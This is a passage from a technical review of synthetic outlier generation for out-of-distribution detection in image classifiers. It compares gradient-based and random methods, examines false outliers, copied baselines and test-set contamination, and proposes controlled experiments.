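ASCOOD does especially well when the background misleads the classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 90% of the waterbirds appear on water and about 90% of the landbirds on land. The OOD images are empty backgrounds, which a classifier may confidently label as birds. ASCOOD accepted 11.4% of them as ID, compared with 31.7% for the next best method. Its training outliers have the same backgrounds as the ID images, so the classifier must use the bird's features to reject them.

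But the gradient's direction may contribute little to this. Regmi also used the gradient only to locate the important pixels, then shuffled them. The table gives the best FPR95 across all the paper's settings for each way of making outliers.

| ID data | Adding the gradient | Shuffling the important pixels | Adding Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 40.8% | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Aircraft | 47.9% | 47.4% | Not tested |
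| Waterbirds | 11.4% | 13.2% | 36.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 46.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 29.9% | 42.6% |

Adding the gradient gives a large advantage in FPR95 only on cars. On Waterbirds, shuffling the same pixels works almost as well, which suggests that the gradient is mainly useful for locating the bird. The paper's main results use whichever kind of outlier worked best on each dataset. Its CIFAR-10 result of 7.7% comes from shuffling random pixels, with no gradient, and its CelebA result from Gaussian noise.

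Regmi suggests that gradient addition does poorly on CIFAR-100 because the classifier is only 76.6% accurate, which makes its gradients unreliable. This cannot be the whole explanation, because noise and shuffling also did slightly better than gradient addition on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was 95% accurate, and noise did better on CelebA, where the classifier was 96.6% accurate.

The result on cars is also hard to interpret because of the step size, a. For Waterbirds, a starts at 300 and falls to 30 during training, whereas for cars it is 0.1 (another part of the appendix gives 1). In Regmi's plots for Waterbirds, outliers made with a step of 1 overlapped heavily with the ID data. Unless the gradients are hundreds of times larger for cars, the altered images probably still show recognisable cars. They would then be false outliers, yet training on them improved detection and raised accuracy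 from 92.7% to 94.2%. This may be because they discourage overconfidence in general, much as training with slightly softened labels does.

ASCOOD also fixes the size of the feature vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which limits how large the logits can get. On cars, this lowered FPR95 from 54.9% to 40.8% with the same kind of outliers. That improvement is nearly as large as the difference between adding and subtracting the gradient.

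Still, ASCOOD's results weaken the case that good outliers require a generator. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data and the energy score for both methods, ASCOOD with gradient addition reached an average FPR95 of 23.1%, compared with 36.0% for Dream-OOD. Almost all of the difference came from textures (25.2% against 60.7%), and Dream-OOD was slightly better on iNaturalist. These averages are not comparable with BOOD's because the test sets differ.

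### Medical images, and the same points with opposite labels

In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023) compared generating training samples in pixel space and in latent space, using medical images. Besides outliers, they generated artificial inliers and trained the classifier to assign them low energy. They tested each classifier on novel classes (unseen diseases or tissues), which are roughly near-OOD, and on modality shifts (entirely different kinds of scan), which are roughly far-OOD.

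One approach takes its latent outliers from VOS and makes its pixel-space outliers by badly damaging training images, without using gradients. It either distorts an image heavily, cuts it into 16 patches and rearranges them, or applies random filters 9 to 19 pixels wide.

The best combination used pixel-space outliers and latent inliers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the ten medical datasets in the main results. Augmix, which supplies the pixel-space inliers, combines several milder image distortions.

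| Outliers | Artificial inliers | Modality shifts | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent (VOS) | None | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| Latent (VOS) | Pixel space (Augmix) | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Pixel space | None | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Pixel space | Pixel space (Augmix) | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Pixel space | Latent | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Pixel-space outliers clearly helped with modality shifts. Their advantage on novel classes was only 1.9 points without artificial inliers and 8.7 with Augmix. This pattern is plausible, because a scan cut into pieces looks more like a different kind of image than like an unfamiliar disease. The best combination improved the detection of novel classes by much more, but it may also use different pixel distortions from the other rows, so the latent inliers may not account for all of the improvement.

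The paper's ablation on skin lesions seems to favour pixel-space outliers more strongly, with an AUROC of 77.3% against 61.5% for latent outliers. The paper describes both as using pixel-space inliers, but the figures match the averages of the main results without Augmix, weighted by the number of test sets of each kind. With Augmix, the same averages are 77.9% for pixel-space outliers and 77.1% for latent outliers. The choice of inliers may therefore explain most of the apparent difference between the two spaces on this dataset.

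The latent inliers are unlikely draws from each class's Gaussian. VOS labels such points "unknown", whereas Narayanaswamy and colleagues label them as members of the class. They could not combine latent inliers with latent outliers, because both would come from the same region. The strong results from these labels suggest that VOS mislabels many class members as outliers on medical images, where a class can include rare but genuine forms of a disease.

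These results count against a general advantage for latent space, but they do not test latent gradient search, because the latent outliers are random feature vectors that are never decoded into images. A direct test would start two searches from the same ID images, one in pixel space and one in latent space through a decoder. Both would follow the gradient of the same score and stop at the same energy. People could then check how many of the images from each search still show the original class.

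## Whether the generated samples mean anything

Searches in both pixel space and latent space produce samples that are added to training with the label "unknown", usually without anyone looking at them. A sample can fail in four ways, some much more harmful than others.

| What the sample turns out to be | Example | Is "unknown" the right label? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original class | A wolf with slightly different fur | No | The classifier learns to reject wolves |
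| Another known class | An ordinary fox, when the classifier knows foxes | No | The classifier learns to reject foxes |
| Nothing recognisable | Abstract shapes and colours | Yes | Often little, because such images are easy to reject |
| A feature vector that no image would produce | A vector with values the network cannot output | There is no image to label | Unclear |

### How each failure arises

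A search can end with an image that still shows the original class, because its score is only a proxy for class membership. A picture shows a wolf if people would call it one, but the energy is computed from one network's logits, which may change as much with a new texture as with a different animal.

A decoder can cause the same failure by ignoring a change in the code. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (Yue, Wang et al., 2021) warns that a generator with one code for the class and another for everything else may learn to ignore the class code, because the other code can contain the same information. Moving the class code then changes nothing in the image. Text embeddings have a milder version of this problem. Mixing the embeddings of two class names, as Du and colleagues did, can easily produce images that are still ID.

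Samples can end up in another known class because the classifier is unreliable where it has no data. Training constrains the logits only near the training images, and a search for high energy moves toward regions where data are sparse. If the search produces a fox in a pose that never occurs in the training set, the classifier may give that fox a high energy, and nothing in the objective corrects the mistake. The risk is greater for methods that ascend the classification loss, such as BOOD.

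Unrecognisable images appear when the search moves latent codes outside the region the decoder was trained on, where nothing determines what it should produce. When Du and colleagues increased the variance of the random noise in Dream-OOD's vectors, pictures made from jellyfish and ladybird features looked less and less like either animal. At the largest variance, 0.2, the images were so far from the ID data that they no longer helped the classifier learn a tight boundary.

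Feature-space methods can generate a vector that no image would produce. In many classifiers, for example, the last features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative, but a Gaussian fitted to them, as in VOS, can produce negative values. If each of 512 features had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 and varied independently, a typical draw would contain about 81 negative values. Training on such a vector still changes the layers after the features.

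Feature vectors can also be too ordinary, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* points out, if the feature space separates normal and abnormal inputs poorly.

### What a false outlier does to training

A false outlier gives the classifier contradictory labels for similar inputs. Suppose the training loss is the ID-or-outlier loss from VOS, and consider a group of images that the network cannot tell apart. If the group contains a share a of all ID images and a share b of all outliers, it contributes

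−a · log q − b · log(1 − q)

to the loss, where q is the probability of being ID that the network gives to the group. The contribution is smallest at q = a / (a + b).

Suppose 25 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-100 show green apples, and a method generates 100,000 outliers, some of which happen to show green apples too.

| False outliers showing green apples | Share of all outliers | Best q for green apples |
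|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.33 |

One false outlier in a thousand is enough to make the ideal network treat green apples as probably unfamiliar, because all the false outliers fall on that one rare kind of image. False outliers could easily cluster like this in practice, since NPOS and BOOD start their searches from unusual members of each class.

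Outlier exposure's loss, which pushes predictions on outliers toward uniform probabilities, has a similar effect. With 100 false outliers and λ = 0.5, the ideal confidence in "apple" would fall to about 0.5, but "apple" would still be by far the most probable class, so accuracy might again not reveal the problem.

A real network may avoid the contradiction by learning to recognise the generator's artefacts. The false outliers would then do less harm, but the network would learn nothing from them about unfamiliar objects.

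It is unclear how many false outliers a detector can tolerate. BOOD's detector failed completely when nearly all its outliers had probably stayed in their classes. The mixed embeddings of Du and colleagues did much better, although the method easily produces images that are still in-distribution. Training on those images gave an AUROC of 90.8% on ImageNet-100 and 87.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.5% and 77.1% for the energy score without outliers. Dream-OOD reached 92.0% and 90.2%. Some false outliers seem to reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

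### Out-of-domain images from ordinary-looking codes

One natural precaution is to keep latent codes similar to the ones the generator normally receives. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, showed how little this guarantees. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10, house numbers and a coloured version of MNIST. Then they tried to make each generator reproduce 128 pictures from other datasets, which included faces, shoes and handwritten characters. Their search takes gradient steps on the code z to minimise

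d(x_target, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where d is the difference between the target picture and the generated one. The penalty ρ grows when the mean, variance or higher moments of the code's values differ from those of a random code.

With codes of 512 numbers, the CIFAR-10 generator reproduced the targets with a mean squared error of 0.0037, a typical error of about 6% of the pixel range. Without the penalty that made the codes look ordinary, the error was 0.0027, so the penalty increased the error only slightly. Almost all the codes passed a statistical test of whether their values could be random draws. Even with its class input fixed to one CIFAR-10 class, a generator could still output a recognisable copy of an unrelated picture.

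The statistical test is weaker than it sounds because it checks only how the values in a code are distributed. Shuffling those values would not change the test result but would generally produce a different image.

This is direct evidence against the assumption, common in GAN-based detectors, that abnormal images have no latent code. It also means that an ordinary-looking code can produce an image from outside the training domain. However, Pasquini and colleagues found such out-of-domain codes by giving their search a target picture to copy. An energy search has no target and might rarely find them.

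The result also depends on the generator. The one trained on coloured digits failed to reproduce the targets. Longer codes and more varied training images made the attack easier. In additional experiments, GANs with a ResNet architecture resisted it even when trained on CIFAR-10.

### Generated samples that miss the real unseen classes

An image can lie outside every known class and still poorly represent the unfamiliar inputs a classifier will receive. Yue and colleagues make this argument about zero-shot learning, where a model receives a list of attributes for each unseen class, such as the colours of a bird, but no images of it. Many methods generate samples from the attributes and random noise, then train a classifier on them. Yue and colleagues argue that these samples often resemble neither the known classes nor the real unseen ones, so the classifier puts its boundary in the wrong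 place and misclassifies many unseen birds as known ones.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model that helps to explain the error. Suppose each input is described by one number. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and real OOD inputs follow one with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The training outliers have the same spread but a different mean, m. The best boundary between the ID data and the training outliers is at m/2.

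| Mean of the training outliers | Boundary | ID inputs rejected | Real OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.003% | 50% |

The last row corresponds to the problem in zero-shot learning, and the first shows the harm from outliers that overlap with the ID data. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, under small adversarial attacks, if the training outliers are at least as far from the ID data as the real outliers, the error grows as they move further away.

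Yue and colleagues blame unrealistic samples on the use of random noise. In a generator, the class attributes are mixed with other properties, such as the viewpoint, so a sample built from the attributes alone lacks some of what a real image has. They propose to start from a real image and replace its class code while keeping the code for everything else. They call the result faithful if it lies among real samples, and prove that this holds if and only if the two codes are disentangled, meaning that each can change without affecting the other.

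Most gradient searches already start from real images, which should help. But an ordinary latent code does not separate an image's class from its other features. In the 2018 GAN method, for instance, the distance penalty is the same for a change of animal as for an equally large change of lighting. SONA, Yoon's diffusion method, aims for a similar separation.

The evidence for this argument comes partly from two-dimensional plots of bird samples and concerns generators that receive class attributes. It does not show how often a gradient search misses the real unseen classes. For open-set recognition, where nobody can list the unseen classes, Yue and colleagues avoid generating them. They regenerate the test image as each known class and reject it if every version differs too much from the original.

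### Few checks of what the images show

I found no human ratings or label audits of outliers generated by gradient search, though some may exist. Sun and Liu's related test of 250 candidates measured whether samples matched an intended class, not whether they were valid outliers.

The closest available audit comes from a method without a gradient search. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects into street photographs, sometimes in place of a known object such as a car. The generator does not always follow the prompt. It may leave a patch of road empty, or replace a car with another car when prompted for a penguin. Checking only that the patch contains an object would not catch the replacement car.

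Ilyas and colleagues use Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text, and give it the names "penguin" and "car". If it identifies a car, they restore the original photograph and its label. After these corrections, they had 11% fewer outliers than attempts. They also reviewed some of the corrected labels by hand but report no error rate.

Grounding DINO found 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars. Restoring them raised average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and false detections) on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Some of this gain may come from having more correctly labelled cars, but removing the false outliers is probably the main reason, since cars are among the most common objects in the data.

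The 11% figure doesn't apply to gradient searches. A prompt for a penguin at least describes something outside the known classes, whereas BOOD and GOOD start from a known class and rely on a classifier to move away from it. Their failure rate could be higher, and collecting a few hundred human judgements per method would be an easy way to find out.

### The case that meaning is unnecessary

The main reason to doubt that outliers need recognisable content is that feature-space methods work without it. NPOS generates feature vectors rather than images, and training on them cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 80.2% to 46.7%. Outlier images sometimes give much worse results. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, an early method that generates outlier images with a GAN had an FPR95 of 87.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100 its FPR95 was 85.4%, compared with 48.7% for the energy score without outliers,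 and accuracy on the known classes fell by eight points.

The model with one number per input shows why this is possible. In that model, only the position of the outliers matters, not what the inputs depict. Mirzaei and colleagues extend the model to more dimensions and show that the outliers' spread matters too. If all the training outliers lie on one side of the ID data, real outliers on the other side go undetected. If the training outliers surround the ID data at the right distance, the worst-case error approaches zero as the clusters become very tight.

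Du and colleagues argue that images contain fine detail about the unknown that feature vectors lack, and Doorenbos and colleagues also call pixel-space outliers superior. But images also train more of the network's layers, so their better results are only weak evidence that recognisable content helps. Detection also improved when Regmi used images with shuffled pixels and when Narayanaswamy and colleagues used rearranged scans, although both methods badly damage the content.

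The street scenes test this more directly. Ilyas and colleagues listed 90 kinds of unusual object, 20 of which also occur in the test sets. Removing those 20 from training lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points with one detector. With another, removing them lowered it by up to 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that do not occur in the test sets lowered it by up to 4.1. Variety seems to matter more than whether the training outliers show the same things as the test images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that correct labels matter more than the number of outliers or what they depict.

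Feature vectors can also fall short in object detection. On a test with obstacles on roads, VOS found only 2.9% of the unfamiliar objects. A detector trained without outliers found 25.5% when Ilyas and colleagues counted all its detections as unknown, and their own method found 85.2%. VOS outliers only train the detector to classify regions it has already proposed, while whole images can also train it to propose regions that contain unfamiliar objects.

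Most tests that favour meaningless outliers use OOD images that differ obviously from the ID data, such as textures or house numbers. The content of the outliers should matter more when the classifier has to reject a new species of bird, which may differ from known species by only a few markings. Even then, a generated bird that people can't name could be a useful outlier, but it must differ from every known class in ways that also distinguish real unfamiliar inputs.

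### Which safeguard prevents which failure

| Safeguard | Original class remains | Another known class appears | Nothing recognisable | Impossible feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the seed | Makes it more likely | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Rejection margin in feature space, as in HamOS | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Text prompt for something else | Helps if the generator follows it | Helps if the prompt avoids known classes | Helps | Does not apply |
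| Filtering the finished images | Helps | Helps if the filter covers every known class | Helps if the filter requires a visible object | Does not apply |

False outliers do the most damage, so staying close to the seed is not enough of a safeguard on its own. Mirzaei and colleagues combine it with text prompts and a filter. They add noise to an ID image, 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise, then use CLIP to guide the denoising towards a related word, such as "nail" for "screw". Before generating images, they discard words that are too similar to the names of the known classes. SynOOD's background words would benefit from the same check.

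Some of their prompts describe damage instead, such as "broken screw". Whether these prompts produce false outliers depends on the task. A broken screw is an outlier for a factory that inspects screws, but a classifier of hardware should still label it a screw.

Their last step discards any image whose CLIP similarity to its original class name is above a threshold. In a test on six datasets with one known class at a time, training on their outliers gave an average AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 62.4% for Dream-OOD's. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because the two methods also differ in their starting points and guidance. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Dream-OOD's images drifting into other styles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in GOOD, which is that the variety of its samples depends on what its diffusion model has learned.

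Filters can also remove good outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues set their threshold at the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and wrong labels. If similarities are spread evenly around this average, the filter discards about half of all unrelated images. It should discard a larger share of the hard outliers, because they resemble the in-distribution class more than most images do, as a nail resembles a screw.

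*Generalize or Detect?* (2024) describes a different filter for street scenes. It removes images where the generator produced no object or a known one, or where a pre-trained segmentation model has very low uncertainty about the new object. Low uncertainty often means the object belongs to a known class. But the model can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, and the filter then removes the most useful outliers.

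A filter should use a different model from the one that guided the search. The search has already changed the image until the guiding classifier no longer recognises the class, so running that classifier again adds little. The filter should also compare the image with every known class. If Grounding DINO is given only the labels "penguin" and "car", it cannot correctly label a truck that the generator has put in place of the car.

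## What comparisons across methods can show

These methods differ in many ways besides the safeguards in the previous section. The table lists the gradient methods first, then those that use random draws or a fixed direction.

| Method | What moves | Score | What ends the search | Makes an image? | Outside data or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRCI (2018) | Latent code of an ID image | Energy, with a distance penalty | Fixed number of steps | Yes | None |
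| BOOD | ID feature near a class boundary | Classification loss | Two steps after the predicted class changes | Yes | Stable Diffusion |
| SynOOD | Starting noise for repainting a photograph | Energy (the published sign is doubtful) | Three rounds | Yes | Stable Diffusion, LLaVA, CLIP |
| GOOD | Partly denoised image | Energy or feature distance | End of denoising | Yes | Stable Diffusion |
| HamOS | Midpoint between two classes | Feature distance | Five rounds | No | None |
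| Adversarial Outlier Exposure | Pixels of an existing outlier | Energy, downhill | One step | Yes | BigGAN |
| ASCOOD | Pixels of an ID image | Logit of the true class | One step | Yes | None |
| VOS | Random draw from a Gaussian | Low density | Keeps the rarest draw | No | None |
| NPOS | Isolated ID feature, plus noise | Feature distance | Keeps the best candidate | No | CLIP in the main experiments |
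| Dream-OOD | Isolated ID feature, plus noise | Feature distance | Keeps distant candidates | Yes | Stable Diffusion |
| NCIS | Random draw in a learned space | Low density | Keeps low-density draws | Yes | Stable Diffusion |
| GCOS | Class centre, in a fixed direction | Scaled distance from the centre | Score reaches a chosen percentile | No | None |
| SBOG | Isolated ID feature, plus noise | Transport cost | Keeps the best candidate above a threshold | Yes, for image data | Stable Diffusion |

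The gradient methods compared here all differ from one another in more than one way. For example, BOOD and GOOD both use Stable Diffusion, but they have different starting points, scores and stopping rules, and BOOD generates about four times as many images. A difference between their published results therefore can't show which of these choices matters.

### Copied baselines

Many comparisons rely on the same training runs. The ImageNet-100 results for VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD in Gao et al. and in Sun and Liu match those in the Dream-OOD paper to the last decimal, and the BOOD and NCIS papers use the same Dream-OOD result. The improvements over Dream-OOD that these four papers report are therefore not independent. If Dream-OOD's published result was worse than usual by chance, all four new methods look better than they should.

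Copying results from an earlier paper can also favor a new method if its starting classifier is better. On CIFAR-100, the classifier that Gao and colleagues trained without outliers had an average FPR95 of 48.3%, whereas the one in the Dream-OOD paper had 80.2% on test sets with the same names. GOOD lowered FPR95 by 28.8 points from its baseline, and Dream-OOD lowered it by 39.9 points from its own. GOOD's proportional reduction is still larger (60% compared with 50%), but some of its 20.8-point lead in final FPR95 probably comes from the better starting classifier. The two baselines may also use different detection scores.

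A copied result also isn't always a method's best. For CIFAR-100, Sun and Liu list GOOD's 25.7% with the 512-pixel diffusion model instead of its better 19.5% with the 128-pixel model, which makes SBOG's lead look larger.

### When other researchers train the same method

VOS has been re-run the most. Li and Zhang retrained it to compare it with HamOS, and *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the ASCOOD paper, also includes it. The table gives average FPR95 with and without VOS outliers. The networks and test sets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

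| Results from | CIFAR-10, energy without outliers | CIFAR-10, VOS | CIFAR-100, energy without outliers | CIFAR-100, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 33.0% | 24.9% | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Li and Zhang | 41.9% | 42.4% | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| Regmi | 38.8% | 38.1% | 54.8% | 53.3% |

The original eight-point gain on CIFAR-10 almost disappears in Regmi's results and becomes a slight loss in Li and Zhang's, although VOS varied widely between their runs. On CIFAR-100, the gain shrinks from 6.2 points to about two.

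Even the ranking of methods can change from one paper to another. On CIFAR-100, Li and Zhang found that CIDER, which trains without outliers, beat NPOS by 1.8 points, but in Regmi's results NPOS beat CIDER by 9.6 points.

On ImageNet-100, results for the same method and test set also vary greatly. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* includes a VOS run that starts from a ResNet-34 pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K.

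| Method | Results from | iNaturalist FPR95 | Textures FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Du and colleagues | 43.0% | 66.1% |
| VOS | Regmi | 21.2% | 65.0% |
| VOS | *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* | 46.0% | 16.5% |
| Dream-OOD | Du and colleagues | 24.1% | 54.0% |
| Dream-OOD | Regmi | 14.5% | 60.7% |

On SSB-hard, Regmi reports an AUROC of 83.3% for Dream-OOD, which would put BOOD 2.5 points behind rather than six points ahead. This weakens BOOD's result on that benchmark, whether Regmi trained a new Dream-OOD model or used an existing one, and even though the selection of test images may differ.

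*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* also tests Dream-OOD and NCIS on four smaller datasets of coloured digits, dog breeds, industrial parts and retinal scans. Average AUROC was 84.6% for a classifier trained without outliers, 85.8% with Dream-OOD and 92.0% with NCIS. On dog breeds, Dream-OOD lowered AUROC from 88.4% to 79.0%, perhaps because its text-guided images suit everyday objects better than breeds that differ only slightly. The paper cites BOOD and HamOS but doesn't include them in this comparison.

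### Different test images within one table

The methods in the dog results may also have been tested on different numbers of images. The dataset has 856 images of unfamiliar breeds. In the paper's main table, ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations, has an FPR95 of 94.04%, which matches 805 errors in 856 images. But the FPR95 values for VOS, Dream-OOD, NCIS and GCOS are all multiples of 5%, and their AUROC values are all multiples of 0.05%. One would expect both patterns from a test on 100 ID images and only 20 OOD images.

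If so, the simple detectors and the outlier methods were evaluated on different test sets. A second clue is that the energy score has an AUROC of 88.4% on the dogs, compared with 58.4% for the largest logit. For a classifier with ten classes, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most log 10, or about 2.3, so a 30-point gap in AUROC would be surprising if both scores were computed on the same network and images.

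With 20 OOD images, a single image changes FPR95 by five points. GCOS's 0% and VOS's 5% would then differ by one dog.

The choice of training run can also affect a comparison. GCOS averages 93.5% AUROC over the four datasets in the main table, ahead of NCIS's 92.0%. In the paper's separate test with five random seeds per dataset, GCOS averages 91.4%, slightly below the same NCIS figure. The paper doesn't give a similar five-seed average for NCIS, so it remains uncertain which method scores higher.

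### Simple detectors without outliers

Some detectors that need no synthetic outliers do about as well as the earlier synthesis methods. In the ImageNet-100 table of Gao and colleagues, ReAct has an average FPR95 of 41.2% and a nearest-neighbour detector has 41.4%, both better than VOS and NPOS. ReAct's AUROC of 91.6% is close to Dream-OOD's 92.0% and BOOD's 92.4%. On SUN, ReAct and BOOD both accept 37.9% of the OOD images.

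In Regmi's ImageNet-100 results, Scale, which only rescales activations at test time, slightly beats Dream-OOD on both FPR95 (35.2% against 36.0%) and AUROC (92.4% against 90.4%). CIDER's FPR95 is lower still, at 31.0%. On CIFAR-100, a network trained to predict image rotation as an extra task has an FPR95 of 35.6%, far below VOS at 53.3% and NPOS at 52.1%.

These simple methods aren't reliable everywhere. Scale, for example, does worse than the plain energy score on car models and much worse on CIFAR-10, where its FPR95 is about 63% in both Regmi's and Li and Zhang's results. A developer who picks the best simple method for each dataset after seeing the test results would overstate what such methods can do.

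The best synthesis results are also clearly better than ReAct's. GOOD with the ordinary energy score reaches 30.8% on ImageNet-100, about ten points lower than ReAct. But a new method should have to beat a well-tuned simple detector on the same network, and its improvement over that detector is often much smaller than its improvement over plain energy.

### Known objects in the test sets

Some images in the usual OOD test sets show objects from the known classes, so a detector is marked wrong for correctly accepting them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, found that such images make up more than half of some OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K.

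Suppose a share c of the test images really belongs to known classes, and the detector accepts these as often as other ID images. If its true FPR95 on the remaining images is F, the measured value is

F_measured = 0.95c + (1 − c)F

If half of the test images labeled OOD are actually ID (c = 0.5), even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%. Two detectors with true values of 10% and 30% would score 52.5% and 62.5%, which halves the difference between them. The labeling errors can also change the ranking, because a detector that wrongly rejects unusual ID images labeled OOD gets a lower measured FPR95.

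This matters most for SynOOD and HamOS, which use ImageNet-1K as ID data. HamOS led by only about one point there. ImageNet-100 has a tenth of the classes, so fewer test images should show a known object, though the error doesn't necessarily fall to a tenth. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO as a replacement and checked each image for objects from the thousand ImageNet classes.

### Gains on the easy test sets

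OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detection, reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Regmi used its set-up to test ODIN, which slightly alters each test image to make the classifier more confident. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, ODIN accepted 44.0% of far-OOD images and 72.5% of near-OOD images as ID, so an average dominated by far-OOD sets would hide most of the difficulty of detecting near-OOD images.

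HamOS, BOOD and SynOOD also had smaller or less consistent gains on near-OOD inputs. Regmi's results on unfamiliar car models suggest that training can make near-OOD detection worse. The energy score without outliers accepted 59.4% of these cars, VOS accepted 63.2%, and NPOS accepted 89.1%, with an AUROC of only 56.0%. CIDER did equally badly without any outliers, so they are probably not the main cause of NPOS's failure. Both methods pull the features of each class together, which may remove the details that distinguish one car model from another.

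Real outliers didn't help much either. When Regmi trained on scenes from SUN as outliers, ordinary outlier exposure accepted 60.3% of the unfamiliar cars. A variant that mixes the outliers with in-distribution images accepted 42.0%, which supports the idea that near-OOD detection needs training outliers close to the known classes.

An experiment on aircraft shows that far-OOD tests can favour the wrong method. Regmi trained on the same kind of synthetic outliers with two different losses:

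| Loss on the outliers | FPR95 on ordinary OOD sets | FPR95 on unfamiliar aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | 3.2% | 72.6% |
| Uniform class probabilities | 6.8% | 55.2% |

The energy loss looks better on the easy test sets but is 17 points worse on unfamiliar aircraft. A researcher who used only the easy sets would choose the wrong loss for this task.

### Leakage through pretrained models

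Methods that use Stable Diffusion or CLIP collect no outliers of their own, but both models were trained on huge collections of web images, which may include some of the test images or many similar ones. If so, these methods can use information about the test outliers that a classifier trained only on ID data would lack.

Overlap of this kind doesn't necessarily invalidate a result. A developer may be free to use the same pretrained model, and the unfamiliar inputs that arise in practice may also resemble web images. But the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform when the unfamiliar inputs are also new to the generator, such as a rare disease or a new kind of sensor fault. It's also unfair to compare such a method with VOS or HamOS as though they all used the same data.

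The VOS re-run on ImageNet-100 suggests how much prior training can matter. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet-1K, VOS reached an average FPR95 of 28.4%, compared with the 49.0% reported for it in the Dream-OOD paper. The re-run figure is lower than the published results of Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS, and of GOOD with the energy score. The pretrained network had already learned 900 classes outside ImageNet-100, some of which may resemble the test outliers.

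VOS improved most on textures and did slightly worse than before on iNaturalist, so direct similarity can't be the whole explanation. Better general features may account for much of the gain. The paper doesn't report the pretrained network's score before outlier training, so the outliers may have contributed little.

What a generator has learned can also limit a method. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results of image-generating methods on textures partly to Stable Diffusion's training distribution, which makes images with similar features hard to produce. Detection then depends partly on how well that distribution matches the test set.

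Researchers could measure leakage by training two diffusion models, one on a broad image collection and one on the same collection without images that resemble the test outliers, while keeping the rest of the method the same. For small datasets such as CIFAR-100, they could also train a generator on the ID images alone.

### Changing only the direction

To isolate the gradient, an experiment would need to keep everything else fixed. For each seed z, it would create the outlier

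z′ = z + r · u

where r is the distance moved and u is a direction of length 1. In one version, u points along the gradient of the score. In the other, u is random. Both versions would use the same seeds, decoder, number of samples and distances. With a diffusion decoder, they should also use the same generation noise for each pair of images. The classifier's initial weights, training schedule and test score should match too.

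A search with many steps can curve, so researchers should measure r between its start and end points. They should also try several distances, because the best distance for a random direction may not be the best for the gradient. They can then choose the distance using validation outliers that are separate from the test sets.

Comparing gradient steps with random steps at equal distance isn't quite a fair test on its own, because random steps are inefficient in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 short random steps would raise the score only about 12% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Random steps would therefore leave more samples inside the original class as false outliers, and the gradient method might perform better only because it produces fewer of them.

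A second comparison should match the final score rather than the distance, by letting the random steps go further or by selecting among more candidates. If the gradient works better than random steps only at equal distance, its advantage is reaching high scores efficiently. If it also works better at equal scores, the direction itself leads to more useful outliers. Reversing the gradient would further test whether moving uphill matters.

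The BOOD, SynOOD, GOOD and HamOS papers don't report this full experiment, though other researchers may have run it. The random controls for BOOD, HamOS and Adversarial Outlier Exposure come close, but the distance moved was unstated or may have differed. The Adversarial Outlier Exposure control also changed the pixels of existing outliers.

Regmi's comparison of adding and subtracting the pixel gradient is the best controlled in one respect, because only the direction changes. On cars, adding it has a 19-point advantage, far larger than the standard deviations of one to two points. On aircraft, the FPR95 difference is about two points, smaller than the standard deviations of around five. But the test used neither a decoder nor random directions.

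It seems feasible to compare the gradient, a random direction and the reversed gradient at one distance in latent space. In BOOD, FPR95 varied by about one point between runs, so five runs per direction should usually be enough to detect a two-point difference. Generating images and training the detector takes roughly 16 hours per run, so the full comparison would take about 240 hours on similar hardware. A feature-space version would take much less compute and could start from HamOS's public code, but it couldn't show how a decoder changes the result.
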